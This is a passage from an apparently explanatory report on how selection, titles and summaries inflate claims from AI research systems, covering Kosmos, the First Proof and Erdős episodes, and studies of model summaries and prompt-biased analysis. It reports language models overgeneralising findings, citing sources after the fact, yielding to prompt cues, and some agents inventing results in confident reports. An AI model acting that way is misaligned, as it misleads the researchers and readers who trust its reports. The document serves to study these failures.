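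Luo and colleagues then tested whether a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could spot such problems as a reviewer. It received either the paper alone or the paper with the system's logs and code, and judged 200 projects for each of four kinds of flaw. Half of the projects in each set had the flaw. The model detected 32 percent of the cases of selection after the fact from the paper alone, and 67 percent when it also had the logs and code. The false alarm rate hardly changed, going from 25 to 27 percent. Accuracy for this flaw rose from 53.5 percent, barely better than chance, to 70 percent, and accuracy across all four flaws rose from 51 to 74 percent.

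Human reviewers might do better or worse, and they would need far longer to read the logs. The false alarms would also be a bigger problem in practice than in a test where half the papers are flawed. If only one paper in ten contained results selected this way, about 22 percent of the reviewer's warnings would be correct.

Each log also covers only the run it comes from. It can show that the software tried 30 experiments and reported the best, but not that people ran the software ten times and kept one run.

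Mitchener and colleagues, who developed Kosmos, state that preliminary runs gave different results with different preprocessing, but they do not show the data. Preprocessing means preparing data for analysis, for example by removing poor samples or changing the scale of the measurements. Some of it happens before a run and some during it. In a study of metabolism in mouse brains, Kosmos itself chose to use a logarithmic scale for the measurements.

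Results may differ because one way of preparing the data is better than another, so a difference is not a sign of misconduct. If the researchers chose a method for technical reasons, without regard to the findings, the earlier runs were just practice. But choosing it because the findings made more sense was a way of selecting results, even if they published the next run exactly as it came out. Without the earlier results, readers can't tell how much a finding depends on the choice of method.

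### Fresh tests and checked proofs

Scientists have always been selective, and they can have good reason to be. A laboratory with ten leads and money to pursue only one should pursue the most promising. This does no harm if the laboratory then runs a new test of the chosen claim.

The arithmetic supports this defence, because choosing the best-looking report inflates only the score used to choose it. The best-looking of ten reports scored 2.18 partly because the judge's error happened to favour it. If a second, independent judge scores only that report, the new error is 0 on average, so the new score averages 1.09, the report's true quality.

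The second test needs new samples, though, if it is to expose a pattern that arose by chance. Mitchener and colleagues report that a specialist corroborated each of their seven discoveries through independent analysis. If the specialist analysed the same data again, this could expose a mistake in the code or a poor choice of method, but not a chance pattern, because the pattern would still be in the data.

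A correct proof remains correct however many failed attempts came before it, so it doesn't need to be confirmed on new samples. But publishing only the successful attempts can exaggerate how reliably a system finds proofs. One example is First Proof, a series of tests run by mathematicians. *First Proof* (2026) posed ten questions from its authors' own research. They had found the answers but not yet posted them online. Anyone could take part in this first round, held in February 2026, and participants ran their own systems.

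OpenAI tried all ten problems with a model that was still in training. It explains in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that for some problems it presented "the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment". Its researchers also sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that looked fruitful, and asked it to expand parts of proofs after experts had commented. OpenAI believed that at least five of the proofs were probably correct. If so, selection doesn't make those proofs less valid, but "five out of ten" is not the rate at which the model would succeed alone on its first attempt. OpenAI acknowledged that the process was less clean than a controlled evaluation.

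The company also thought at first that its proof for a sixth problem, problem 2, was likely correct, but later concluded it was wrong. People who choose among proofs by judgement will sometimes choose one that looks right but is wrong, so the defence of selection holds only for proofs that someone has properly checked.

For the second round, First Proof's organisers ran every system themselves "to have total clarity about prompts and human interaction" (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Each system had one attempt and 24 hours, with no human help. Thirty experts then graded the proofs without knowing which system wrote them. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) describes a similar procedure for the October round, again with one attempt per question.

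According to First Proof (2026), each of the ten problems in the October results was solved by at least one of the five systems, if flaws in citations and writing are set aside. The best single system, ProofCouncil, solved nine. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, tested directly, solved seven, and a system built on a freely downloadable model solved none. Somebody who published only the best answer to each problem could report a perfect score for "AI" with correct proofs, even though no single system solved all ten.

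ProofCouncil also calls several models many times and checks their output, so it can improve on a single attempt. It is fair to count this improvement in its score because the software works without human help and the organisers published the cost, which was $1,888 for the ten problems, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra. The October round also deducted points for wrong answers, so a system could score better by withholding an unreliable proof than by submitting it.

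Outside such tests, readers need to know how many problems a system attempted. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results from about 4,000 attempted problems (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*), a success rate of about 9 percent.

Another remedy is to choose the problems at random before anyone knows the outcome. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) drew 200 recent mathematics papers at random and took one unproven conjecture from each. OpenAI models proposed a proof or counterexample for 82 conjectures on the first attempt. Two further attempts at the unsolved ones, with stronger models, added 26 and 17. About 84 percent of these 125 answers passed a check by another copy of the same model, but no human experts checked them.

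The random sample also gives a different picture of the typical success. Among the counterexamples from the first two attempts that passed the check, about 60 percent were standard examples that a specialist would try early on. Some seemed to work because the mathematicians had forgotten to write down a condition. For instance, one model refuted a conjecture in number theory with the trivial group, which has only one element and which the mathematicians probably never meant to include.

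## How a new title or summary changes a claim

The title and summary shape how readers understand a report, and some readers look at nothing else. Bolder wording is more likely to rely on an extra assumption than to introduce a wrong number, and readers can accept that assumption without noticing.

### From a change of slope to a sequence of events

The Kosmos finding on Alzheimer's neurons shows how such assumptions build up. To check the finding, the researchers gave the system's data-analysis agent the dataset and one statement to test. It held that a score averaged from ten named matrix proteins "declined nonlinearly with pseudotime", with a significant breakpoint after which the decline was steeper. The table begins with that statement and moves to bolder wordings, some published and some constructed for illustration. (ECM stands for extracellular matrix.)

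| Wording | Origin | Assumption it adds |
|---|---|---|
| A score for ten matrix proteins "declined nonlinearly with pseudotime" | First part of the tested statement | None beyond the data and the method of ordering the pools |
| Matrix score changes slope at 0.58 on an ordering axis | Constructed, but close to the rest of the tested statement | The decline has a sharp bend, not a gradual curve |
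| Matrix loss follows tau accumulation | Constructed from the Kosmos paper's "ECM failure is downstream of tau accumulation" | The axis represents time, and the bend marks when the loss happens |
| Temporal ordering of disease-related events in Alzheimer's disease | Heading in the Kosmos paper | The study dated several events, and these neurons represent the disease |
| "the sequence of molecular events leading to tau accumulation" | Launch announcement by Rodriques and Hinks | The events come before tau accumulates and contribute to it |

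Even the tested statement goes slightly beyond the test result. A smooth curve that gradually steepens would also fit better than a straight line, and could give a similar p-value in the Davies test. "Declined nonlinearly" covers both this curve and a line with a sharp bend, but "breakpoint" describes only the second. The word "significant" can also mislead, because it refers to a statistical test in the statement, but most people would take it to mean "important" in a title.

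"Matrix loss follows tau accumulation" leaves out the axis, so an ordering by similarity reads as an ordering in time. It also treats ten proteins as the whole matrix and the bend as the moment of loss, although the score was already falling before the bend. The claim also depends on the gap being real between 0.50, where pools become mostly tau-positive, and the bend at 0.58. If the 44 pools were spread evenly along the axis, only three or four would lie in that gap.

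The paper's own wording is more careful because it introduces the claim with "suggesting that", which a title would probably drop. But the paper also refers to the matrix's "failure", which is a claim about function, although the study measured amounts of protein.

The heading about temporal ordering is harder to judge. It is fair as the name of a method, and the caption of the accompanying figure calls it a "temporal ordering method", but without the word "method" it reads like a result. Ordering events requires dates for at least two of them, with a margin of error for each, and this analysis has only one fitted breakpoint and an approximate point at which tau appears.

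Rodriques and Hinks probably took the phrase "leading to tau accumulation" from the objective that people gave Kosmos, which ended with nearly the same words. Anyone who summarises a project by adapting its research question risks presenting the question as the answer. In the follow-up paper, Foiani and colleagues used the heading "Temporal Ordering Of Molecular Responses To Tau Accumulation", which reverses the direction by describing the events as responses to tau. That heading isn't neutral either, because they also suggest that some early changes, including those in the matrix, could help to start the disease process.

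Each assumption added to a title lowers the chance that the whole title is right, or at best leaves it unchanged. Suppose the plain statement has a 90 percent chance of being true, and each of three added assumptions has an 80 percent chance of holding if the earlier ones hold. A title that includes all three then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 46 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show how a title can be more likely wrong than right even though each assumption seemed reasonable.

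All five repeat analyses supported the statement given to the agent, which corresponds to the first two rows of the table. Neither they nor the comparison with gene-activity data tested whether the matrix fails after tau arrives, let alone a sequence of events. But a summary could truthfully put "confirmed in five repeat analyses" under any of the titles, and most readers would assume the analyses had confirmed that title.

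An accurate title can be short. "In neurons from ten brains, matrix proteins decline faster late in pseudotime" has 12 words, which would fit Nomad's limit for a poster headline. But it is less exciting, and a newcomer would have to look up "pseudotime", so a well-meaning editor might write "late in the disease" instead.

### Press releases and abstracts

Researchers have studied for years how people rewrite scientific findings, mostly in medicine. These studies cover papers by human scientists, so they are only indirect evidence about edited AI reports. But the task is similar, since in both cases someone condenses a long technical account into a short one that others will read first.

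In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared health research papers with the press releases and news stories about them. They collected all 462 health research press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in one year, and 668 related news stories. They counted a claim as exaggerated if it went beyond the one in the paper. Judging this can be subjective, as the BMJ editorial *Preventing bad reporting on health research* points out, so they limited themselves to three kinds of change.

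| Exaggeration relative to the paper | Press releases with it | News stories with it, if the press release had it | News stories with it, if the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A causal claim from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| A conclusion about humans from animal research | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The last two rows correspond to the relation and the population in a claim. The first row adds a recommendation, which a paper may not have contained.

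The difference between the last two columns is large, but it doesn't prove that press releases caused the exaggeration in the news, because some findings may tempt both press officers and journalists to exaggerate. Still, the universities' press releases already contained much of the exaggeration. Sumner and colleagues also found little evidence that exaggerated press releases got more coverage, so the universities may have gained nothing by exaggerating.

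A comparison with the published paper doesn't reveal exaggeration in the paper itself. In *Reporting and Interpretation of Randomized Controlled Trials* (2010), Isabelle Boutron and colleagues examined 72 reports of trials whose main comparison had shown no statistically significant difference. Such disappointing results give researchers a motive for spin, which is reporting that makes results look better than the data warrant. Boutron and colleagues found spin in 18 percent of the titles and 58 percent of the abstracts' conclusions. Spin was especially likely in these trials, so the rates don't apply to medical papers in general. Titles may have contained less spin because a trial's title often just names the treatment and the patients, while a conclusion leaves room for interpretation. Most reports by autonomous research systems need a title that states a finding, and such titles may be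 closer to conclusions in how often they contain spin.

In *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, Boutron, Altman and colleagues (2014) tested whether spin affects readers. They took published abstracts of cancer trials with a non-significant main result and a spun conclusion, and rewrote each one to remove the spin but keep the results. Of 300 clinicians, half read an original abstract and half read a rewritten one. All of them rated how beneficial the treatment was, from 0 to 10.

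Clinicians who read the spun abstract rated the treatment 0.71 points higher on average. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 1.35, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice as large. If one reader were picked at random from each group, the reader of the spun abstract would give the higher rating about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 if the spin had no effect. Readers of the spun abstract were also keener to read the full article, but ratings of the study's importance did not differ significantly. They judged the trials slightly less rigorous, so these experienced readers seem to have noticed a problem even though the wording still raised their ratings of the treatment a little.

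The effect was larger among people without medical training. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news stories*, Boutron and colleagues (2019) asked patients and caregivers to read news stories about drug research and rate how likely the treatment was to help.

| Research behind the news story | Average rating with spin | Average rating without spin |
|---|---|---|
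| Laboratory or animal studies | 7.5 | 5.8 |
| Early trials without randomisation | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| Later randomised trials | 7.2 | 4.9 |

The reader of the spun story would give the higher rating in about 68 to 74 of 100 random pairs of readers, one from each group. Lack of training may not explain the whole gap between these trials and the one with clinicians, because news stories and abstracts differ in more than their audience.

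Two differences limit how far these studies apply to edited AI reports. A press officer usually starts from a peer-reviewed paper whose authors have already moderated their claims, whereas someone who curates a Kosmos report starts from machine-written text that tends to overstate its claims, and might tone it down. A university also promotes only a finding, while the developer of an autonomous research system promotes the system too, and may care more about how independently the system appears to have made the discovery than about the size of an effect. The medical studies did not measure this kind of exaggeration.

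### Summaries by language models

People aren't the only ones who write the summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, had ten language models summarise scientific abstracts and articles, and compared 4,900 summaries with the originals. They looked for three changes that make a claim broader:

- A statement about the people in a study becomes a statement about people in general.
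- A result in the past tense moves to the present ("the drug reduced pain" becomes "the drug reduces pain").
- A description turns into a recommendation.

Most of the models broadened claims, even when the instructions asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26 to 73 percent of cases. According to Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, models were about twice as likely to overgeneralise when asked for accuracy as when asked for a simple summary. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones. All of these models are now well over a year old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. It is more worrying that the accuracy instruction failed, because asking a model to be accurate is the obvious remedy.

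Peters and Chin-Yee also found that, compared with summaries written by people, the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad generalisation. If people generalise too broadly in 20 percent of summaries, for example, an odds ratio of 4.85 means that the models do so in about 55 percent, or 2.7 times as often. Live Science overstated the difference by reporting the ratio as "five times more likely".

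The human summaries in this comparison came from a specialist setting, and PsyPost's *AI chatbots often misrepresent scientific studies and newer models may be worse* notes that they may differ from what people write for the general public. Together with the press-release study, this suggests that a summary's purpose matters as much as who writes it. Specialists who summarise for other specialists stay fairly close to the paper. Universities seeking publicity add causal claims and claims about humans that are not in the paper. The models broadened findings even though they had nothing to promote. The percentages from the two studies can't show who distorts findings more, because the researchers counted different things in different texts.

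News coverage of the study also exaggerated its findings. *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, a news item from Peters's Utrecht University, opens by reporting "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73 percent of cases. But the study measured whether a summary was broader than its source, and a broader claim can still be true. The 73 percent figure was also the top of a range across three models.

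Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that what counts as a mistake depends on what a summary is for. This is fair for a patient who wants to know roughly what a study found and would gain little from a list of the hospitals involved. It is less convincing for the title of a research report, because other scientists may cite the title or build on it without the details that limited the claim.

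In a follow-up, *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) studied how different readers interpret sentences like "statins reduce cardiovascular events". Linguists call such a sentence a generic because it describes a whole category without specifying how many or which members. Laypeople took generics to apply more widely than most scientists did, and found them more credible. Language models did so even more than laypeople. A scientist can therefore write a title that colleagues find suitably limited, but that the public and the next model to process it will read as a stronger claim. "Matrix loss follows tau accumulation" is also a generic, and it doesn't mention brains, a cortical layer or a sample size.

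Kosmos's raw text shows a subtler form of the same tendency. In a study of mouse brains, the share of certain unsaturated fats in one type of membrane lipid was 0.3100 in mice that had cooled down and 0.2999 in mice that had received the same treatment but stayed warm. Untreated mice were in between, at 0.3063, and did not differ significantly from either group. Kosmos called the shift "modest yet coherent" and interpreted it as a sign that the brain rebuilds its membranes to cope with cold. An expert evaluator rejected this interpretation, partly because of the value for the untreated mice. An editor who looked only for missing hedges would have let the sentence pass, because "modest" hedged the size of the shift but not the doubtful explanation.

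### Solutions that already existed

A single word can inflate a claim of novelty by making a search result sound like a discovery. This happened publicly in October 2025 with GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, and the Erdős problems, a collection of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* retraces how a claim grew over several social media posts. It began as a report that GPT-5 had found a 20-year-old solution to a problem that a website still listed as open. Mark Sellke, a mathematician, then wrote that the model had helped find solutions to ten problems "listed as open", along with partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", all of which had "been open for decades".

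Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", as Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems* (2025) reports. GPT-5 had found papers, previously unknown to Bloom, that already solved the problems. On the site, "open" means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution. According to The Decoder, the researchers admitted the mistake, and most of the original posts disappeared. (The Decoder itself quotes Bloom as writing "misinterpretation", which shifts some of the blame from the writer to the reader.)

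The number of problems stayed at ten, but their description changed from "listed as open", meaning that a database marked them as open, to "previously unsolved", meaning that nobody had solved them. Weil could reuse the phrase "found solutions" because it can mean either finding solutions in a library or producing new proofs. An accurate title would have been "GPT-5 finds published solutions to ten problems listed as open". Finding those papers was useful, since the maintainer of the list had missed them, but it is different from producing a proof.

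AI systems have since produced the kind of result that Weil announced too early. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, resolved Erdős problem 728 with a computer-checked proof. OpenAI released 372 mathematical results that October. The 2025 posts are still wrong, but such errors are now harder to notice because a claim of ten new solutions no longer sounds surprising.

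A correct new proof can also be given too broad a title. Erdős stated some problems ambiguously, and Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. A system might prove an easier version that the wording allows. "Solves an Erdős problem" would then be true of the problem as worded on the website, but not of the question mathematicians had in mind.

### Novelty and direction in a heart study

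Kosmos's fourth discovery raises similar questions about what was new. It concerns SOD2, an enzyme that protects cells from harmful forms of oxygen, and heart fibrosis, a build-up of scar-like tissue. Kosmos used Mendelian randomisation, a method that relies on people inheriting gene variants more or less at random. If people with variants that raise SOD2 have less fibrosis, the enzyme probably helps reduce it, as long as the variants don't affect the heart in some other way.

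Rodriques and Hinks list the result among four "novel contributions to the scientific literature", and add that earlier work had documented the enzyme's role in mice. The abstract of the Kosmos paper also refers to four novel contributions, but the body puts this one under the heading "Kosmos adds additional support to existing findings with novel methods". A reader could conclude either that the finding was new or that only the method was new.

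The details allow a more precise description:

- The link between SOD2 and fibrosis was not new. Besides the mouse research, an earlier study had found a correlation in people.
- The genetic evidence for a causal effect in people is the main addition, according to the paper.
- Kosmos also proposed a molecular mechanism, in which a gene variant disrupts a site where a small RNA molecule binds. That idea is more original but has less support, since the site doesn't match any that current databases predict.
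- The method was not Kosmos's idea. The objective named Mendelian randomisation and even the software packages to use.

"Novel" could refer to any of these, and some are much better supported than others. The causal estimate is the best supported, because a separate human analysis of the same data gave nearly the same result (−0.258, compared with Kosmos's −0.231).

Both numbers are negative, so more SOD2 is associated with less fibrosis. Yet the paper's title for the discovery is "SOD2 as a driver of myocardial fibrosis in humans". Most people would conclude from "driver" that SOD2 causes the scarring, though a geneticist might use the word for any causal factor, including a protective one. Rodriques and Hinks get the direction right when they write that high levels of the enzyme "may causally reduce" fibrosis. They also mention that the study measured T1, a property of heart tissue in magnetic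 resonance images. T1 rises with swelling as well as fibrosis, so the accuracy of even a title with the right direction would depend on how well T1 indicates scarring.

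## Reports regenerated from human-written summaries

When an editor changes only a report's title, a careful reader can notice that it disagrees with the unchanged body. For the Kosmos finding on Alzheimer's neurons, the system instead wrote a new report from the researchers' titles and summaries. The title and body of a regenerated report are likely to agree because the model wrote the body to match the title.

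### How a summary becomes the machine's conclusion

A person's summary can shape a regenerated report in four steps:

1. The title and summary enter the prompt, the text that a language model receives before it writes.
2. The model draws on trajectories that fit the summary, because its task is to report that finding.
3. Results that don't fit are more likely to drop out or shrink to a caveat.
4. The model writes the text and attaches citations, so the person's conclusion reads like one that the system reached by itself.

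Mitchener and colleagues document the inputs. They do not report the prompt's wording, how the system chose among the trajectories, or whether it could reject a summary. The second and third steps are therefore inferences from how language models behave in other tasks.

A run of 35 cycles with up to ten tasks each could produce as many as 350 trajectories, and a typical Kosmos narrative uses eight or nine, so a model regenerating a report from a summary has many to choose from. If the summary says that matrix loss follows tau accumulation, the model could easily leave out a notebook that complicates this claim by showing that the matrix score was already falling before tau appeared. If the summary said only "matrix proteins along pseudotime", the same notebook would be an obvious one to include.

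Regeneration also makes edit counts a poor measure of the human contribution. Lange and colleagues could count every word that people inserted into the paper produced with The Agentic Scientist, but a regenerated report could contain no inserted words even if a person supplied its central claim.

The method also has advantages. It can include evidence that the system found after the first report, and it applies a correction throughout the text, whereas someone editing by hand may miss a sentence. Having to cite a source for each statement could also expose an unsupported summary.

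A citation doesn't prove that the source led to the statement. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that models answering questions from retrieved documents sometimes wrote the answer first and then cited whatever passage looked close enough. On questions based on Wikipedia, roughly one citation in seven was unfaithful in this sense, and training that rewarded correct answers did not reduce the rate. These were short answers, not research reports, and a source that the model didn't use may still support the statement. In a regenerated report, however, the conclusion comes first by design, and the search for sources follows.

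### Prompts that take a side

*Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) defines confirmation bias in language models as a tendency to align answers with assumptions or cues in the prompt, without implying that the models hold beliefs. Researchers have measured this tendency in many tasks, but few of those tasks resemble rewriting a research report.

*Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer, 2025) tested the summarising task closest to regenerating a report. Two models summarised 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, both with no assigned role and in the role of a judge, a prosecutor or an attorney for one side. Other models then listed the facts in each decision and checked which ones the summaries included. Summaries written in the attorney role generally included fewer facts than those written with no role. In the attorney role, the models had to give arguments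 that support the client and then facts to substantiate them, which resembles the order of work in a regenerated report.

The omissions didn't clearly favour the client, though. In criminal cases, the defence summaries included a larger share of the helpful facts than of the unhelpful ones, by 1.2 or 4.1 percentage points depending on which model checked them. Summaries without a role favoured the defence at least as much, with a difference of 4.7 or 4.8 points.

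Three annotators with Swiss legal training saw a much larger difference when they read summaries of five criminal cases. They judged all the defence summaries by one of the models, o1, to be favourable to the defence, compared with fewer than 20 percent of its prosecution summaries. The role may have changed the argument and emphasis more than the balance of facts. The role was also a stronger influence than a title, because the prompt told the model to argue for a client.

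The closest parallel for the selection of evidence comes from data analysis. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents the same data and the same question, such as whether immigration affects support for the welfare state, and told them all to analyse the data rigorously. The prompts differed only in a short paragraph that stated a belief. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and then chose one to report.

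Agents prompted with opposing beliefs reported estimates that differed by 0.020 on average, which is 72 percent of the 0.028 gap between human research teams with opposing views. When the researchers scrambled the data so that immigration had no real connection with welfare attitudes, a gap of 0.008 remained.

The gap was close to zero in the first round, grew as the agents decided what to try next, and widened further with the choice of a final result. In regeneration, the analyses already exist and the system only chooses among them, so the full 72 percent shouldn't carry over. But Miao and colleagues found that the choice of a final result contributed substantially to the gap on all four questions they studied.

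Two agents also interpreted nearly identical negative estimates differently. One treated the estimate as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare, while the other attributed it to differences between countries and planned a further adjustment. Such choices are hard to detect in a finished report. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86 percent of the 160 analyses, and most of the human reviewers agreed for 31 of the 40 they checked.

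A larger experiment suggests that a hint alone has less effect. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports 4,946 AI analyses of three datasets. The prompts described the hypothesis as implausible, described it as plausible, or were neutral. Two others encouraged the agent to look for support, and the stronger of these encouraged it to try many analyses until one worked. Switching from "implausible" to "plausible" shifted conclusions only modestly. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the strongest encouragement than with the "implausible" prompt, depending on the dataset. An AI auditor rejected 57 percent of the analyses with the strongest encouragement, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

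The two experiments used different models and prompts, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Which one better predicts the effect of regeneration depends on how the system uses the summary. If the system treats the summary only as background, the effect may be modest. But instructing the system to write up the summary's finding is closer to encouraging it to find support for that finding.

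A prompt can influence a model's output without stating a belief. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) reports that hints about a desired outcome moved models' estimates toward that outcome and away from the true effects, which the researchers had built into the data, even though the evidence stayed the same.

Most experiments on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy, ask for opinions or short answers, so they are less relevant here. In *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026), six models agreed more with a stance when the prompt nudged them toward it, but the questions concerned moral judgements, preferences and open debates. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) asked 14 models about 42,000 factual questions. The most harmful wording presented a wrong answer as something "we think", which cut average accuracy from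 57 to 28 percent. These figures don't transfer to regenerated reports, because a model regenerating a report can draw on notebooks, but the direction of the effect may. Correct suggestions also raised every model's accuracy, so an accurate human summary could improve a report in the same way that an inaccurate one could distort it.

### The Kosmos replication runs

Kosmos's developers also put finished claims into prompts when they checked two of its discoveries. In these checks, the data-analysis agent received a dataset with the claim and ran a new analysis, so it could have refuted the claim.

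One was Discovery 6, the breakpoint in matrix proteins. The other was Discovery 7, on the entorhinal cortex, a brain region where tau tangles appear early. In ageing mice, Kosmos found lower activity of the genes for flippases. These enzymes help keep a fatty molecule off the outer surface of a neuron, where it acts as an "eat-me" signal to microglia, the brain's immune cells. Kosmos proposed that the lower activity makes the neurons vulnerable to removal by microglia.

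| Discovery | Data | What the prompt contained | Runs that supported the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Original neuron pools | The full claim, including the breakpoint at 0.5754 and the 3.47-fold acceleration | 5 of 5 |
| 6 | Published gene-activity data | An instruction to calculate the matrix score and compare three groups | 5 of 5 |
| 7 | Original mouse data | The full claim, including its interpretation | 5 of 5 |
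| 7 | Independent mouse data | The same claim | 5 of 5 |
| 7 | Human Alzheimer's data | The same claim | 4 of 5 |

The first row is strong evidence that the calculation was correct. The prompt named the ten proteins and the axis, so any competent analysis should arrive at nearly the same breakpoint. Five matching results make a coding error or an invented number very unlikely. Invented numbers are worth checking for because some agents in the pilot runs by Bertran and colleagues wrote confident reports with made-up results. The Kosmos agent also went beyond its instructions by bootstrapping, which recalculates the breakpoint on random resamples of the data to see how much it varies.

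But the prompt also fixed the choices that could have led to a different answer. No run had to pick its own matrix proteins, so the agreement doesn't show whether another reasonable set would give the same breakpoint, or any breakpoint. The number in the prompt may matter too. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that numbers in a prompt bias models' answers, and that reasoning reduces the bias without removing it. The number can't change what correct code calculates, but it could affect whether an agent counts a breakpoint at 0.50 as support for one at 0.5754.

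The prompt in the second row is the most neutral because it doesn't mention an expected direction. In all five runs, the score fell from healthy controls to Alzheimer's neurons without tangles, and fell again in those with tangles. These results are stronger evidence of the decline than results from a leading prompt would have been, but the runs didn't retest the breakpoint.

The claim for Discovery 7 mixes measurements with interpretation. The data recorded gene activity, so they could show that flippase genes became less active in neurons and genes for engulfing cells became more active in microglia, but not that the fatty molecule had moved to the outside of the neurons or that microglia had eaten any neurons. The prompt presented the loss of flippases as "implying" more eat-me signals, and a single verdict of support covered the whole statement. In the human data, the agents had to apply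 a claim about ageing to a comparison between two stages of Alzheimer's disease. Four of the five still supported it, and the paper doesn't describe the fifth result.

The request itself may have influenced the verdicts. For Discovery 7, the main text says that the developers prompted the agent to "confirm" the claim, while the methods section says "test". *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) describes an experiment in which 14 language models acted as judges. Some answered inconsistently up to 66 percent of the time when a question about the same content switched between positive and negative phrasing. Better instructions can help. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to find a hidden rule about number sequences by proposing examples. The models often tried examples that fitted their current guess, and instructions designed to counter this raised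 their success rate from 42 to 56 percent. The game is far simpler than an analysis of brain data, but an agent that tests a claim could receive similar instructions.

Five runs with the same model, data and prompt are also weaker evidence than five independent checks. Suppose an agent supports a true claim in 95 percent of runs and a false one in 50 percent. If its mistakes are independent across runs, all five runs are about 25 times as likely to support a true claim as a false one. But if a false claim in the prompt misleads the agent in either all five runs or none, the ratio is only about 1.5.

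Testing the agent on false claims would help to establish which case applies. The developers could have asked it to test a breakpoint at 0.3, for example, or an increase in matrix proteins, but they report no such control. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues built a comparable contrast into SocSci-Repro-Bench, a set of 221 tasks in which agents try to reproduce social science results, by including results that nobody can reproduce because data are missing.

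### A three-way comparison

To isolate the effect of regeneration, researchers could keep the trajectories the same and change only the title and summary. They would need three versions:

- **Raw:** the title and summary that the system first wrote.
- **Curated:** the title and summary that people wrote to replace them.
- **Neutral:** a description of the topic and data without a result, such as "Changes in matrix proteins along pseudotime".

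The researchers would have to repeat only the writing step, but many times for each version, because a model's output varies even when the prompt doesn't. Readers who don't know which version produced a report would then list its claims, compare their quantity, population, relation, certainty, novelty and credit, and record which trajectories the report cites. Before generating any reports, the researchers should list the trajectories that complicate the finding, so that they can count how often reports from each version omit them.

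If 60 percent of the neutral reports and 30 percent of the curated ones mentioned a certain complication, the researchers would need about 40 reports per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

They should also score tone separately from facts, as *Reporting Under Pressure* does for statistical reports. In the legal experiment by Cho and colleagues, counting favourable and unfavourable facts would have missed most of the difference that human readers saw.

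If only the curated reports differ from the rest, the person's wording changed the claims. If the raw and curated reports agree with each other but not with the neutral ones, stating a conclusion in the summary influences the report, whoever wrote the summary. If all three agree, the evidence probably determined the text. A fourth version with a deliberately false summary would show whether the system can reject a false conclusion. Experts would still have to check the claims against the notebooks, because a curated report that differs from the others could be the most accurate.

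Mitchener and colleagues describe a final report generated from the curated text, but not one generated from a raw or neutral summary. The experiments by Bertran, Cho and their colleagues include neutral prompts for comparison, but neither starts from a person's rewritten summary of a machine's earlier findings.

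## Edits that correct the machine's mistakes

When a person's summary differs from the raw report, the mistake may be in the raw report. The value of editing depends on how many mistakes the system makes and whether editors find them.

### How many of Kosmos's statements were right

In the accuracy test by Mitchener and colleagues, scientists confirmed 79.4 percent of Kosmos's 102 statements. The paper gives only percentages, but the counts in the table fit all of them.

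| Type of statement | How the scientists checked it | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | By analysing the dataset themselves | 85.5% (47 of 55) |
| Literature | By searching for published evidence | 82.1% (23 of 28) |
| Interpretation | By judging whether it followed from the report's context | 57.9% (11 of 19) |

A Kosmos narrative contains about 25 claims, so at this rate about five would be wrong. Interpretations account for under a fifth of the statements but 8 of the 21 mistakes. Mitchener and colleagues suspect that Kosmos treats statistically significant results as scientifically valuable even when they are not.

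The right edit depends on the mistake. In one group of mice, Kosmos reported a very strong negative correlation between certain membrane fats and carnosine, a molecule that binds metals. The scientist who repeated the analysis found only a weak, non-significant correlation and concluded that the software had mixed up the values of some mice. An editor would have to delete the claim of a strong correlation. Kosmos also claimed that carnosine has "specialized roles" at the cell membrane. The evaluator agreed that carnosine binds metals but found little support for a special role at the membrane, partly because carnosine dissolves in water. Here an editor could keep part of the sentence.

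The 79.4 percent figure is based partly on text that people had already repaired. The scientists could answer "unsure", for example if a statement was ambiguous or lacked key information. Mitchener and colleagues reviewed these answers, and if the statement was at fault, they clarified it or supplied more information and asked for a definite verdict.

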